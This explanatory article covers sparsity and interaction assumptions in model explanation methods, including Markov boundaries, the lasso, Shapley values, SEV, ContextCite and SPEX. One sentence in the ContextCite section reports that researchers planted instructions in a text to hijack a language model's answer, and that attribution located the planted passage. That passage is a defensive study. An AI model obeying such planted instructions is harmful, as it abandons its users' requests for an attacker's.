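# Sparsity of predictive features and the structure that explanation methods may assume

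## What it means for few features to carry the prediction

In statistics and machine learning, a feature is one input variable of a model, such as a gene's activity, a pixel, or a word or sentence in a prompt. The features of a prediction problem are sparse when only a small share of them has a non-negligible effect on the prediction, and dense when many of them each contribute a little, so that no small subset carries all the predictive information. Explanation methods trace a model's output back to its features. Many assume sparsity before using any data, some assume another structure, and some try to assume none.

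Suppose a model predicts five-year survival from 10,000 gene measurements for each of 200 patients. A doctor who asks why one patient received a poor prognosis would probably like an answer that names five genes. Whether five genes suffice can have different answers for the biology, the model and that one patient. The data alone will rarely settle the question, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of five genes, and 200 patients are far too few to distinguish the sets that predict survival from those that fit by chance. Most explanation methods therefore add some assumption of their own.

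### When a set of features suffices

A set S of features suffices for an outcome Y if, once the features in S are known, the remaining features do not change the probabilities of Y. Statisticians say that Y is conditionally independent of the remaining features given S. In the medical case, five genes suffice if any two patients with the same values on those five have the same chances of survival, whatever the values of their other 9,995 genes. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) connect this definition to prediction error in *MinShap*. Suppose that only the true probabilities minimise the error measure, and that the best possible predictor is among the models under consideration. Then the best predictor on S does as well as the best predictor on all features exactly when Y is conditionally independent of the remaining features given S.

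The full set of 10,000 genes always suffices, so sufficiency alone does not favour a short list. A Markov boundary is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. In a causal diagram, it consists of the direct causes of Y, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects, a characterisation that *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) uses. The last group also helps predict Y. For example, if both a disease and a drug can cause a rash, knowing whether the patient takes the drug changes what the rash implies about the disease.

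A feature can fall outside a Markov boundary because it is useless or because another feature already supplies the same information. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, separated these cases with an example of five features that each take the value 0 or 1. The outcome Y is 1 when exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is 1. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ is always the opposite of X₃. Predicting Y requires X₁, which makes it "strongly relevant". X₂ and X₄ are "weakly relevant" because prediction requires one of them, and either will do. X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant because they add nothing in any combination. Someone who screens genes one at a time could miss relevant genes in a case like this, because none of the five features alone shifts the odds of Y from fifty-fifty, although X₁ and X₂ together determine it.

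This small problem has two Markov boundaries, {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₄}. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) proves that every Markov boundary contains all the strongly relevant features and none of the irrelevant ones. When a problem has several boundaries, they differ in which weakly relevant features they contain.

Several Markov boundaries can exist even when no feature is an exact copy or mirror image of another. In *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, Statnikov and Aliferis (2010) constructed an example with three genes, A, B and C. Neither A nor B determines the other, yet they carry the same information about the outcome, so {A, C} and {B, C} are both Markov boundaries, and they remain so with unlimited data. An analyst who stops at {B, C} gets a perfect predictor set but misses A, which is a cause of the outcome, while B is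 only a correlate. The intersection property rules out such cases, and Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013), in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, name it as a sufficient condition for a single boundary. Roughly, it requires that if A is superfluous given B, and B is superfluous given A, then both are superfluous, which is not true of features that can stand in for each other.

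Gene data seem to contain many such stand-ins. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled the records of 1,372 breast cancer patients, drew random samples from them and listed the 100 genes most strongly associated with survival in each sample. With 100 patients per sample, two lists shared 1.33% of their genes on average; with 600 patients, they shared 16.56%. Even the higher figure is inflated, because two samples of 600 from the same pool share many patients. Yet predictors that Kim trained on different samples of 200 patients made the same prediction for about 91% of new patients, although they still misclassified almost 39% of patients.

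Kim's lists rank genes one at a time, so they are not Markov boundaries, and much of the disagreement between them is sampling noise that more patients would remove. Statnikov and Aliferis tried to isolate the disagreement that would remain. They searched simulated data that closely mimic real gene measurements for equally predictive sets with no superfluous genes. From 4,500 samples upward, the number of such sets stopped falling and stayed between 53 and 279. Some of those sets may differ in ways that even 30,000 samples cannot detect, but one would expect this levelling-off if the redundancy lies in the biology.

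The question "which genes matter?" can mean two things. *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes finding one minimal set of features that predicts as well as possible from finding every feature with any relevance to the outcome. The minimal set is enough for a laboratory that wants a cheap test, but a biologist looking for drug targets needs all the relevant genes, which may be numerous even when the minimal set is small.

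Strict sufficiency is also a harsh standard, because even a feature with a tiny effect belongs to the boundary. *Towards Rigorous Interpretations* (Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue, 2021) uses an explicit tolerance instead. In its example, Y = X₁ + αX₂, where the two features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Leaving out X₂ adds α²/3 to the error variance, so an analyst who tolerates an added variance of η can drop X₂ whenever α²/3 ≤ η. Calling a prediction "sparse" always implies a threshold like this, even if it is unstated.

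In the medical case, the number of features needed depends heavily on the threshold. In a cohort of 295 breast cancer patients, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, found a significant association with survival for 26% of individual genes and for more than 90% of random sets of over 100 genes. They attribute most of this to cell division, since 58% of the genes they measured correlate with an index of it. Suppose, as a simplification, that survival depends only on the rate of cell division and that each gene is a noisy reading of that rate, with as much noise as signal. Five genes then recover five sixths of the variation in the rate, and fifty recover 98%. If no loss of accuracy is allowed, the prediction needs all 10,000 genes, but almost any five predict fairly well. Sparsity also depends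 on the representation, the set of variables in which one judges it, because an analyst who could measure the rate of cell division directly would need only that one feature.

### Sparse data, sparse models and short explanations

So far, sparsity has been a property of the data-generating process, meaning that the outcome has a small Markov boundary, at least up to some tolerance. People also use the word for a trained model that responds to few of its inputs and for a single prediction that has a short explanation.

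Linear regression gives the plainest example of a sparse model. It predicts the outcome as

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ,

and the coefficient vector (b₁, …, bₚ) records how far the prediction moves when each feature rises by one unit. With 10,000 genes and 200 patients, ordinary least squares breaks down, because infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data perfectly. The lasso gets around this with a penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients. For n patients it minimises

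(1/2n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ |bⱼ|,

where a larger λ means a heavier penalty. If the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the result is easy to state: each least-squares coefficient moves towards zero by λ, and any coefficient smaller than λ becomes exactly zero. With λ = 0.3, a coefficient of 0.8 shrinks to 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.2 vanishes.

A lasso model with five non-zero coefficients is sparse by construction, since its output doesn't depend on the other 9,995 genes. This sparsity proves nothing about the biology, because a heavy enough penalty would also leave only five genes in the cell-division example, where every gene carries a little information. Wan and colleagues point out that the set of genes the lasso retains need not be sufficient.

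Sparse data do not guarantee a sparse model either. TabPFN and TabICL are neural networks that read a whole table at once and predict a missing column without further training, and they take in every column they receive. Wan and colleagues ran them on 3,450 synthetic tasks for which the Markov boundary was known exactly. Restricting the input to the boundary columns cut median error by 12% for TabPFN, 18% for TabICL and 35% for ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients and so hardly ever sets one to zero. The improvement shows that the other columns had been affecting the predictions, although in theory they should have made no difference.

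The basic experiment for explaining a single prediction is ablation, in which an analyst removes or masks some of the features and records how the model's output changes. The analyst can then fit a simple model, called a surrogate model, to the results of many ablations and read it as an explanation of the complex one. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models that answer questions from a supplied text, with each sentence of the text as a feature. It deletes a random selection of sentences, computes the probability that the model would still write the same answer, and repeats this a few dozen times. It then fits a lasso regression that predicts this probability, on a log-odds scale, from which sentences are present. The regression's coefficients are the attributions, or scores for how much each sentence contributed.

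One example is an answer about the weather in Antarctica, drawn from a text of 98 sentences. The surrogate was fitted to only 32 ablations, so the regression had fewer observations than unknowns, as with 200 patients and 10,000 genes. The sparsity assumption made the problem solvable. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The lasso tends to produce short lists like this, but the language model's own probabilities also support the result. They fall into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or deleting those two sentences.

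Even a dense model can have a short explanation for every prediction. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, the value of x₁ selects one of the other 999, and the output equals the selected feature. Each prediction then depends on only two features, but the model as a whole needs all 1,000. If the data follow the same rule, the same is true of the outcome. Afchar and colleagues therefore define two problems, finding a single smallest set of features for all inputs and finding a smallest set for each input, which may differ between inputs.

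A sparse model comes closest to guaranteeing a short explanation, because no prediction can depend on more features than the model uses. But a model that uses 50 of 10,000 genes is very sparse, and a list of all 50 is still tiresome to read. Sparsity in the data guarantees even less, because a ridge regression may spread its weight over thousands of superfluous genes, and then no faithful explanation of its individual predictions will be short. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, treat compactness as a property of the explanation itself, measured by the effort it demands of a reader, and note that it often conflicts with faithfulness to the model. Any method can print only its five highest scores, but the designer chose that length, so it is not evidence that few features matter to the model or in the world.

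### Value functions and Shapley values

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so every ablation needs a rule for replacing them. A value function v(S) is such a rule, giving the model's output when only the features in S are available. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 explanation methods all use such a function and differ in three choices: how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they track, and how they summarise the results. To remove features, some methods replace them with zeros, some blur the image, some retrain the model without them, and some average the output over plausible values of the missing features.

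The most common summary among these methods is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It starts with no features, adds them one at a time, notes how much v changes when feature j arrives, and averages that change over all possible orders of arrival. With p features,

φⱼ = (1/p!) Σ [ v(P ∪ {j}) − v(P) ],

where the sum runs over all p! orders and P stands for the features that arrive before j.

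Suppose a model scores patients on two genes by f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. Each gene's value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. A patient with +1 on both genes scores 4. If neither gene is known, the average score is 0, so v(∅) = 0. If only gene 1 is known, the terms containing x₂ average to 0, so v({1}) = 2. Similarly, v({2}) = 1.

| Order of arrival | Gene 1 adds | Gene 2 adds |
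|---|---|---|
| Gene 1, then gene 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gene 2, then gene 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The Shapley values add up to 4, the gap between this patient's score and the average score. The genes contribute 2 and 1 separately but 4 together. The extra 1 is an interaction, a joint effect of several features that is not the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits it evenly between the two genes. The arithmetic is simple here because the genes are independent. When features depend on one another, the result depends on whether v fills in a missing gene without regard to the known one (marginal Shapley values) or conditional on it (conditional Shapley values).

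Because Shapley values average over the orders in which features are added, they can be nonzero for every feature even when the model uses only one. Zheng and Raskutti describe a chain in which X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise and Y is X₃ plus noise. The Markov boundary of Y is X₃ alone. If v measures how much of the variation in Y a set of features accounts for, the Shapley values are 11/6 for X₃, 5/6 for X₂ and 2/6 for X₁, because X₁ and X₂ can add information when they come before X₃. A model that uses only X₃ gets the same scores, provided that v is computed by predicting a missing X₃ from the other features.

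### What a method may take for granted

An exact calculation for 10,000 genes would need the value of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Practical methods evaluate a tiny fraction of these and lean on structural assumptions, things they take for granted about the features before seeing the data. Five are common:

- Sparsity: only a few features, or a few combinations of features, have a non-negligible effect on the prediction.
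- Independence: the value of one feature carries no information about the value of another, so a method can fill in missing features without looking at the known ones.
- Locality: close to the input in question, a complicated model behaves like a simple one, for instance a linear one.
- Few interactions: the output is nearly a sum of separate effects of single features and joint effects of small groups.
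- Smoothness: small changes in the features produce small changes in the output, so that one evaluation is informative about its neighbours.

Researchers disagree about what structure an explanation method should assume. Some hold that few features matter in most problems worth explaining, and that a method should exploit this. Others let many features matter but assume that few of them interact. More sceptical researchers think that prediction often depends on a great many small effects, which a short list of features misrepresents. A fourth group would rather assume no structure and accept the extra computation. The four groups disagree about what evidence can establish that a problem is sparse, how much harm a wrong assumption does, and how explanations behave when features depend on one another.

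## The case for assuming that few features matter

The usual argument for assuming sparsity starts from a shortage of data. In their textbook on statistical learning, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman advise analysts to "bet on sparsity" by using a procedure that works well when few features matter, because "no procedure does well in dense problems". An analyst who follows this advice gains a great deal if few features matter and loses little if many do, since the alternatives would have failed as well.

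*The Simulator* (2016), which presents software for statistical simulations, repeats the textbook's comparison of the lasso with ridge regression. The lasso had a much smaller error when few features affected the outcome. Ridge regression did slightly better when many did, but neither method predicted particularly well in that case.

Betting on sparsity makes sense only while data are scarce. Tibshirani, quoted in Gelman (2013), allows that a method could recover a dense truth from a large amount of data per parameter. *Optimal Estimation and Prediction for Dense Signals in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2012) explains that in dense problems the error often vanishes only if the ratio of features to observations falls towards zero, while in sparse problems it can vanish even as that ratio grows without limit. An analyst with 10,000 genes and ten million patients would not need to bet, but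 one with 200 patients has to assume something. The book review *stats for high d data* argues that any regression method that could work in such cases must impose structure that the data do not supply. Sparsity is one candidate, but there are others, such as the ridge penalty's bias towards many small coefficients.

### What the bet can win

Suppose an outcome is a linear function of p features plus noise with variance σ², only s of the features have non-zero coefficients, and an analyst has n observations. The excess error of a fitted model is the average squared gap between its predictions and the true linear function. Fitting all p features by least squares gives an excess error of σ²p/n on the training inputs, because each estimated coefficient adds σ²/n whether or not its feature matters. An analyst who knew the s relevant features in advance could fit only those, which would reduce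 the excess error to σ²s/n.

Without that knowledge, the analyst pays an extra factor of about log p, as Tibshirani and Wasserman (2017), in *Sparsity, the Lasso, and Friends*, explain. When n and p are large, no method can guarantee an error below about 2 log p times that of the informed analyst, and a search for the best subset of features stays within about 4 log p times it. The achievable error is therefore of the order σ²s·log(p)/n. With 400 features, 500 observations and five relevant features, the differences are large:

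| Method | Excess error (in units of σ²) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the five relevant features, if known | s/n | 0.01 |
| Sparse method, up to a constant | s·log(p)/n | 0.06 |
| Least squares on all 400 features | p/n | 0.80 |

With the constant factors of 2 and 4 included, the middle figure becomes roughly 0.12 to 0.26, which is still far below 0.80. Least squares also does much worse on new cases than on the training inputs. If the features are normally distributed, its excess error on new cases is p/(n − p − 1), or about 4.

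The logarithm arises because a useless feature looks useful only when it happens to correlate with the noise, and the largest of p such chance correlations is about √(2 log p) standard errors. That is 3.5 standard errors for 400 features and only 4.3 for 10,000. If the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, a lasso penalty at this level removes nearly all the useless ones. It also shrinks each relevant coefficient by σ√(2 log(p)/n), and the squares of five such shrinkages add up to 0.12σ². An analyst can therefore add thousands of candidate features with little increase in error, as long as few of them are relevant.

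A direct search for the best five of 400 features would have to compare about 83 billion sets, and no known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in general. The lasso replaces this search with a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve quickly. In a convex problem, if no small change can improve a solution, that solution is the best one overall.

To come close to the s·log(p)/n rate, the lasso also needs features that are not too strongly correlated. Genes whose expression levels rise and fall together may well violate this condition. Without the condition, Tibshirani and Wasserman's guarantee for relevant coefficients of constant size weakens to the order of s√(log(p)/n). In the example this is 0.55, again up to a constant, so most of the guaranteed advantage over least squares disappears.

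### Whether the truth has to be sparse

Gelman asked how to think about the bet on sparsity in social science, where "no effects are clean and no coefficient is zero". The usual reply is that coefficients don't have to be exactly zero. According to *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019), approximate sparsity is often enough: a few features matter substantially and the rest explain very little. The survey calls even this a very strong assumption.

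Leaving out small effects adds little error, as a variation on the example shows. Let the other 395 features each have a true coefficient of 0.01σ instead of zero, and let all the features be uncorrelated with variance one. Leaving the 395 out adds 395 × 0.01², or about 0.04, to the excess error. Estimating them by least squares adds 395/500, or 0.79. The analyst therefore predicts better by leaving out these real effects, and the same holds for any feature whose coefficient is below σ/√n, here 0.045σ. Even an ideally tuned ridge penalty on the 395 features would only reduce the added error from 0.040 to 0.038.

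Here, assuming sparsity is useful even though the assumption is false. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (2025) takes the argument further by arguing that when features vastly outnumber observations and the true model is dense, an analyst can't estimate the coefficients correctly and might as well use a sparse predictor, which can still predict well. A sparse predictor also saves money, for example when a hospital's prognostic test measures five genes instead of thousands.

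This defence justifies a sparse method's predictions, but not the usual interpretation of the genes it selects. *Bad estimation, good prediction* warns that researchers often report these genes as "important variables" and treat them as possible targets for treatment. In the cell-division example, almost any five genes predict fairly well, but it would be false to say that those five matter and the others do not. This hardly matters for a prognostic test, which only needs to predict well. But an explanation is a claim about which features matter, so sparsity must be at least approximately true of whatever it explains.

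Proponents can also look for sparsity in a different representation. Tibshirani's version of the bet requires only that the truth be sparse "in some basis", and a larger set of candidate variables gives more chances of finding one. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) tests a related idea in finance. It compares two ways of choosing weights that fit the historical data exactly. One minimises the sum of their absolute values, which gives a sparse solution, and the other minimises the sum of their squares, which gives a dense one. The sparse solution outperformed the dense one only when the set of candidates was very large. Even a larger set does not guarantee this advantage, which depends on whether the selected variables carry real average returns.

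### Reasons a person can use

Some researchers defend sparsity on the grounds that people can follow only short explanations. A doctor or a loan applicant can consider three reasons, but probably not three hundred. These researchers often cite the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two.

In 2016, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an early method built on short explanations. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it, LIME sets random subsets of an input's features to zero and records the classifier's score each time. It then fits a lasso regression to the results, giving more weight to altered inputs that stay close to the original. The lasso penalty makes the explanation easier to read and may reduce the number of classifier runs needed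 for a faithful surrogate model.

Limited human attention is a good reason to want short explanations, but it is not evidence that short explanations are accurate. That evidence has to come from the decisions of trained models, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examine in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* using a measure called the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV).

In the paper's leading example, a model denies someone a large loan for lack of a credit history. The applicant has a job, a bank account and no criminal record, but these do not outweigh the missing history. If having a credit history would be enough to reverse the decision, the SEV is 1, no matter how many features the model uses.

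To calculate an SEV, one compares the case at hand with a reference case, which has typical values for every feature and which the model classifies the other way. The measure has two versions:

- SEV⁻ is the smallest number of features that one must change from the actual values to the reference values to reverse the decision.
- SEV⁺ starts from the reference case and is the smallest number of features that one must change to the actual values to produce the decision.

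SEV⁺ and SEV⁻ can differ for the same person. Suppose an applicant rents a home, wants more than $10,000 and has a high-school education, while the reference applicant has a mortgage, wants between $5,000 and $10,000 and has a bachelor's degree. The model rates the first applicant as a high credit risk and the reference applicant as a low one. If the reference applicant asks for the larger loan, the rating rises to high, so SEV⁺ is 1. If the first applicant asks for the smaller loan, the rating stays high until either housing or education changes too, so SEV⁻ is 2.

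Sun and colleagues computed both values on six datasets for four standard kinds of model: lasso-penalized logistic regression, ridge-penalized logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They had not yet adjusted any of the models to give short explanations. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest average among the models.

| Dataset | Predicted outcome | Features | SEV⁺ | SEV⁻ |
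|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | 7 | 1.0–1.1 | 1.1–1.5 |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 14 | 2.0–3.0 | 1.1–1.2 |
| MIMIC-III | Death in hospital | 14 | 4.3–5.3 | 1.1–1.2 |
| German Credit | Loan default | 20 | 1.0–1.1 | 1.3–1.7 |
| FICO | Payment at least 90 days late | 23 | 1.0–1.3 | 2.5–3.6 |
| Diabetes | Return to hospital within two years | 33 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The Diabetes row covers only the two logistic regressions because the published figures for the other two models are identical to the FICO figures, probably because of a copying error. Most of the averages are between one and three. The clearest exception is SEV⁺ for hospital deaths, where someone starting from the reference patient has to copy four or five of the actual patient's values before the model predicts death.

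On the Adult data, a sparse model had only slightly shorter explanations than a dense one. The lasso model, with 88% of its coefficients at zero, had an average SEV⁺ of 1.95, compared with 2.30 for the ridge model, which had almost none at zero. Sun and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards a low SEV⁺. The resulting model had no zero coefficients, yet its average SEV⁺ was 1.00. Accuracy on the Adult data barely changed, but on the Diabetes data the same kind of adjustment lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 62% to 56%.

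A low SEV⁺ or SEV⁻ can mislead on its own. Suppose a linear model rejects applicants who score above zero. The reference applicant scores −0.1, and each of the real applicant's 20 feature values adds 0.15, for a total of 2.9. Giving the reference applicant any one of these values raises the score to 0.05, so SEV⁺ is 1. But all 20 features contribute equally, and the real applicant stays rejected until every one is changed to its reference value, so SEV⁻ is 20. SEV⁺ is low only because the model almost rejects the reference applicant. Similarly, SEV⁻ can be low because the model barely rejects the real applicant.

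Low values of both versions are much stronger evidence. If both equal 1 in a linear model, a single feature must account for more than half of the difference in score between the applicant and the reference. The averages for COMPAS, German Credit and the linear Diabetes models are fairly close to this pattern. In the MIMIC-III data, several features usually combine to produce a prediction of death, although changing one is often enough to reverse it.

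SEV also measures something different from attribution scores. On the COMPAS data, Sun and colleagues changed features one at a time, starting with those scored highest by LIME or by SHAP, a widely used set of tools for estimating Shapley values. On average, they had to change about half of the seven features to reverse a prediction by the boosted trees. When they searched directly for the smallest set, they had to change only 1.1 on average. The features with the highest scores are therefore not always the ones that need to change to reverse a decision.

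### Sparse explanations of language models

ContextCite applies the sparsity assumption to language models by fitting a lasso regression to random deletions of sentences from the prompt. Each time, a separate coin flip decides whether each of the d sentences stays. The regression predicts log-odds, which suit a linear model better than probabilities because they can take any value, not just those between 0 and 1. The method can attribute a whole response or a single statement within it.

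LIME gives more weight to ablations that leave the input nearly intact, whereas ContextCite weights all ablations equally. ContextCite's surrogate model therefore has to predict both the effect of deleting half the text and the effect of deleting one sentence.

In the Antarctic weather example, 32 ablations were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain this with the theory behind the bet on sparsity. If k of d sentences affect the response, the number of ablations needed is on the order of k·log(d). For two sentences out of 98, this is about 9, up to a constant factor. Ordinary least squares would need at least 99 ablations to determine 98 coefficients and an intercept.

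The lasso is better justified in ContextCite than in gene studies. Its good error rate requires features that are not strongly correlated, and biologists cannot choose how genes vary together. ContextCite decides whether to include each sentence with a separate coin flip, so these features are independent even when the sentences are closely related in meaning.

The coin flips cannot make the effects sparse, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the sparsity assumption separately. They had Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, summarize news articles from CNN DailyMail and answer questions about Wikipedia articles from Natural Questions, using 1,000 examples from each dataset. For each sentence of a response, they deleted the source sentences one at a time and counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the response sentence by a factor of at least two.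 Often only a few sources were relevant, even when the text was long. The articles averaged 32 sentences in CNN DailyMail and 103 in Natural Questions. With few ablations, the lasso also predicted the effects of new ablations more accurately than least squares did.

This is direct evidence about the model's behaviour, but the test can miss relevant sentences in two ways. If two sentences both state the answer, deleting either one alone may change nothing, so the test counts neither. The threshold also excludes small effects, even when they are large in combination. Ten sentences that each change the probability by a factor of 1.5 would all fail the test, although together they would change it about 58-fold if their effects multiply. The lasso's accuracy on new ablations helps answer this objection, because random ablations delete many sentences at once and would reveal large combined effects.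 A user can check any single prompt the same way by setting aside a few ablations and comparing their results with the surrogate model's predictions.

The scores also identified sentences that mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the probability of the response fell. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or outperformed scores based on attention weights, gradients, semantic similarity and deleting single sentences. In another experiment, they planted instructions in a text to hijack the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. A successful attack of this kind is a nearly ideal case for the sparsity assumption because one passage overrides everything else.

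Later methods made less use of the lasso. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, agree that attributions tend to be sparse in tasks such as summarisation and question answering, but they score each source by deleting only that source, without a regression that forces scores to zero. To save time, they first delete whole paragraphs, keep the few whose removal matters most, and then test the sentences within those. Sparsity still helps, because most paragraphs are ruled out before the sentences are tested.

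In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) keep the linear surrogate model but drop the sparse fit. Their method, AT2, uses attention weights, which record how strongly each of the language model's attention heads draws on each earlier word. A source's score is a weighted sum of the attention it receives from all the heads. AT2 learns one coefficient per head from 2,000 training examples with 32 ablations each, and reuses these coefficients for every new prompt. Scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run of the language model, while the lasso needs at least 32 runs. The scores were about as accurate as those of a lasso fitted to many ablations.

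AT2 can do without a sparsity penalty because it has many more ablations than coefficients to estimate. ContextCite estimated 98 coefficients from 32 ablations. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, AT2 estimates 1,024 coefficients from 64,000 ablations. It assumes instead that the same heads are informative across prompts. The results support this assumption, since coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well on news summaries and question answering as coefficients learned from those tasks. The responses may still depend on only a few sentences, but AT2 can find those sentences without assuming this.

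## The case for assuming few interactions instead of few features

A surrogate model that gives each word one score and adds up the scores works poorly when words change each other's effects, as "not" does in "not bad". Some researchers therefore let many features matter, but assume that only a few of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of n features have a non-negligible effect. A model that adds up the effects of 100 words, all of which matter, is sparse in this sense because it uses only 100 of about 10³⁰ possible combinations.

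### Splitting an output into interactions

Suppose a model scores the sentiment of a review that contains the words "not bad". An analyst masks one or both words and records the score: 0 with neither word visible, −1 with only "not", −3 with only "bad", and +2 with both. The Möbius expansion writes each output v(S) as a sum of coefficients, one for every combination T of visible features:

v(S) = Σ I(T) over all T within S, where I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|L|) v(L) over all L within T.

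Here |T| is the number of features in T, also called its order. Each coefficient is the part of the output that smaller combinations do not explain. In the example, "not" has the coefficient −1, "bad" has −3, and the pair has 2 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = 6.

The Shapley values look very different. "Not" adds −1 if it comes first and 5 if it comes after "bad", for an average of 2. "Bad" adds −3 if it comes first and 3 if it comes after "not", for an average of 0. Someone who saw only these two scores would conclude that "bad" is irrelevant, although masking it lowers the output from 2 to −1.

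The expansion converts any 2ⁿ outputs into 2ⁿ coefficients and back, so it requires no structural assumption. A method introduces one when it assumes that most of the coefficients are close to zero.

The Fourier expansion contains the same information in a different form:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T) over all T, where F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S) over all S.

The sign depends on whether S and T share an even or odd number of features. In the example, the coefficients are −0.5 for the empty set, −1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1.5 for the pair.

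These sign patterns are orthogonal, so the product of any two different patterns averages to zero over all masks. Orthogonality keeps noise small. Suppose every recorded output contains an independent error with variance σ². A Möbius coefficient for ten words is a signed sum of 1,024 outputs, so its error variance is 1,024σ². A Fourier coefficient is a signed average, and the error variances of all the Fourier coefficients add up to only σ². Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, blame noise amplification for the practical failure of an earlier algorithm that searched for Möbius coefficients directly. They search in the Fourier representation and convert the result afterwards.

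However, some effects are less sparse in the Fourier form than in the Möbius form. An effect that appears only when five particular words are all visible has one nonzero Möbius coefficient but 32 nonzero Fourier coefficients, all of the same magnitude.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

A lasso regression on all combinations of up to five features would have about 79 million unknowns for an input of 100 words. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) chooses its masks so that it doesn't have to list them.

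It starts with eight random sets of features and combines them in every possible way to form 2⁸ = 256 masks. A feature that occurs in two of the combined sets cancels out. It then runs the model on each mask and takes the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. Each of the 256 results is a sum of many coefficients from the full expansion, and every coefficient falls into exactly one sum. This is useful only if large coefficients are rare. With 50 large coefficients, each has roughly an 83% chance of being the only large one in its sum.

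SPEX finds out which combination a large coefficient belongs to by flipping the same set of features in all 256 masks, so that visible features become masked and masked ones visible, and running the model again. The flip reverses a coefficient's sign if it affects an odd number of the features in its combination. For example, flipping "not" reverses the sign for the pair "not" and "bad", but flipping both words does not. After several flips, each combination has its own pattern of sign changes, which identifies it.

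SPEX chooses the flips with a BCH code, which is an error-correcting code. With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, the pattern identifies any combination of up to five features. In the basic decoder, the number of features plus the number of signs reversed by noise must not exceed five. The decoder can therefore identify a pair when up to three signs are wrong, but it can identify a group of five only when every sign is correct.

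Once SPEX has identified a combination, it estimates the coefficient and subtracts it from the sums that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in a sum, so the search continues until it finds nothing more. SPEX uses three independent collections of random sets and makes about 3 × 256 × 5 log₂ n model calls in total. That is roughly 25,000 calls for 100 features and 38,000 for 1,000, although 1,000 features have about 100,000 times as many combinations of up to five features.

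Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks:

- Sentiment: 160 film reviews, from eight words to more than 1,000, which the small classifier DistilBERT rated as positive or negative. The features were words.
- HotpotQA: 100 questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, with up to 127 sentences as features.
- DROP: 100 questions that require operations such as counting or sorting, with up to 1,024 words as features. A Llama 3.2 model with three billion parameters answered these and the HotpotQA questions.

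They measured faithfulness by R² on 10,000 new random masks per input. An R² of 1 means the surrogate predicts the model's outputs perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting their average. On short inputs, SPEX was competitive with methods that list every interaction. On long inputs, where those methods cannot run, it was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score features separately.

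In a case study, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. Scoring each word separately attributed this error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

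Kang and colleagues also report that only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent of the coefficients in their surrogates are non-zero. This is weak evidence of sparsity because SPEX looks for coefficients in only 768 sums, so for an input of several hundred words it would return a tiny share of the 2ⁿ possible coefficients regardless of the model. The faithfulness scores are better evidence, since a surrogate with few terms could not predict new outputs well if the model's response to masking depended on many terms.

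### What the hierarchy assumption adds

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model calls by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If three features have an important joint effect, smaller groups of those features usually matter too.

To test this, they ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images until R² exceeded 0.9. They then listed the feature combinations with the largest coefficients and calculated, for each one, what share of the groups formed by removing one feature were also on the list. The average was consistently above 80%. This measure is lenient because a single feature scores 100% whenever the constant term is on the list, so a model with no interactions would also score 100%. A stricter measure, which requires every smaller group to be on the list, also supported the hierarchy, though less strongly as the list grew.

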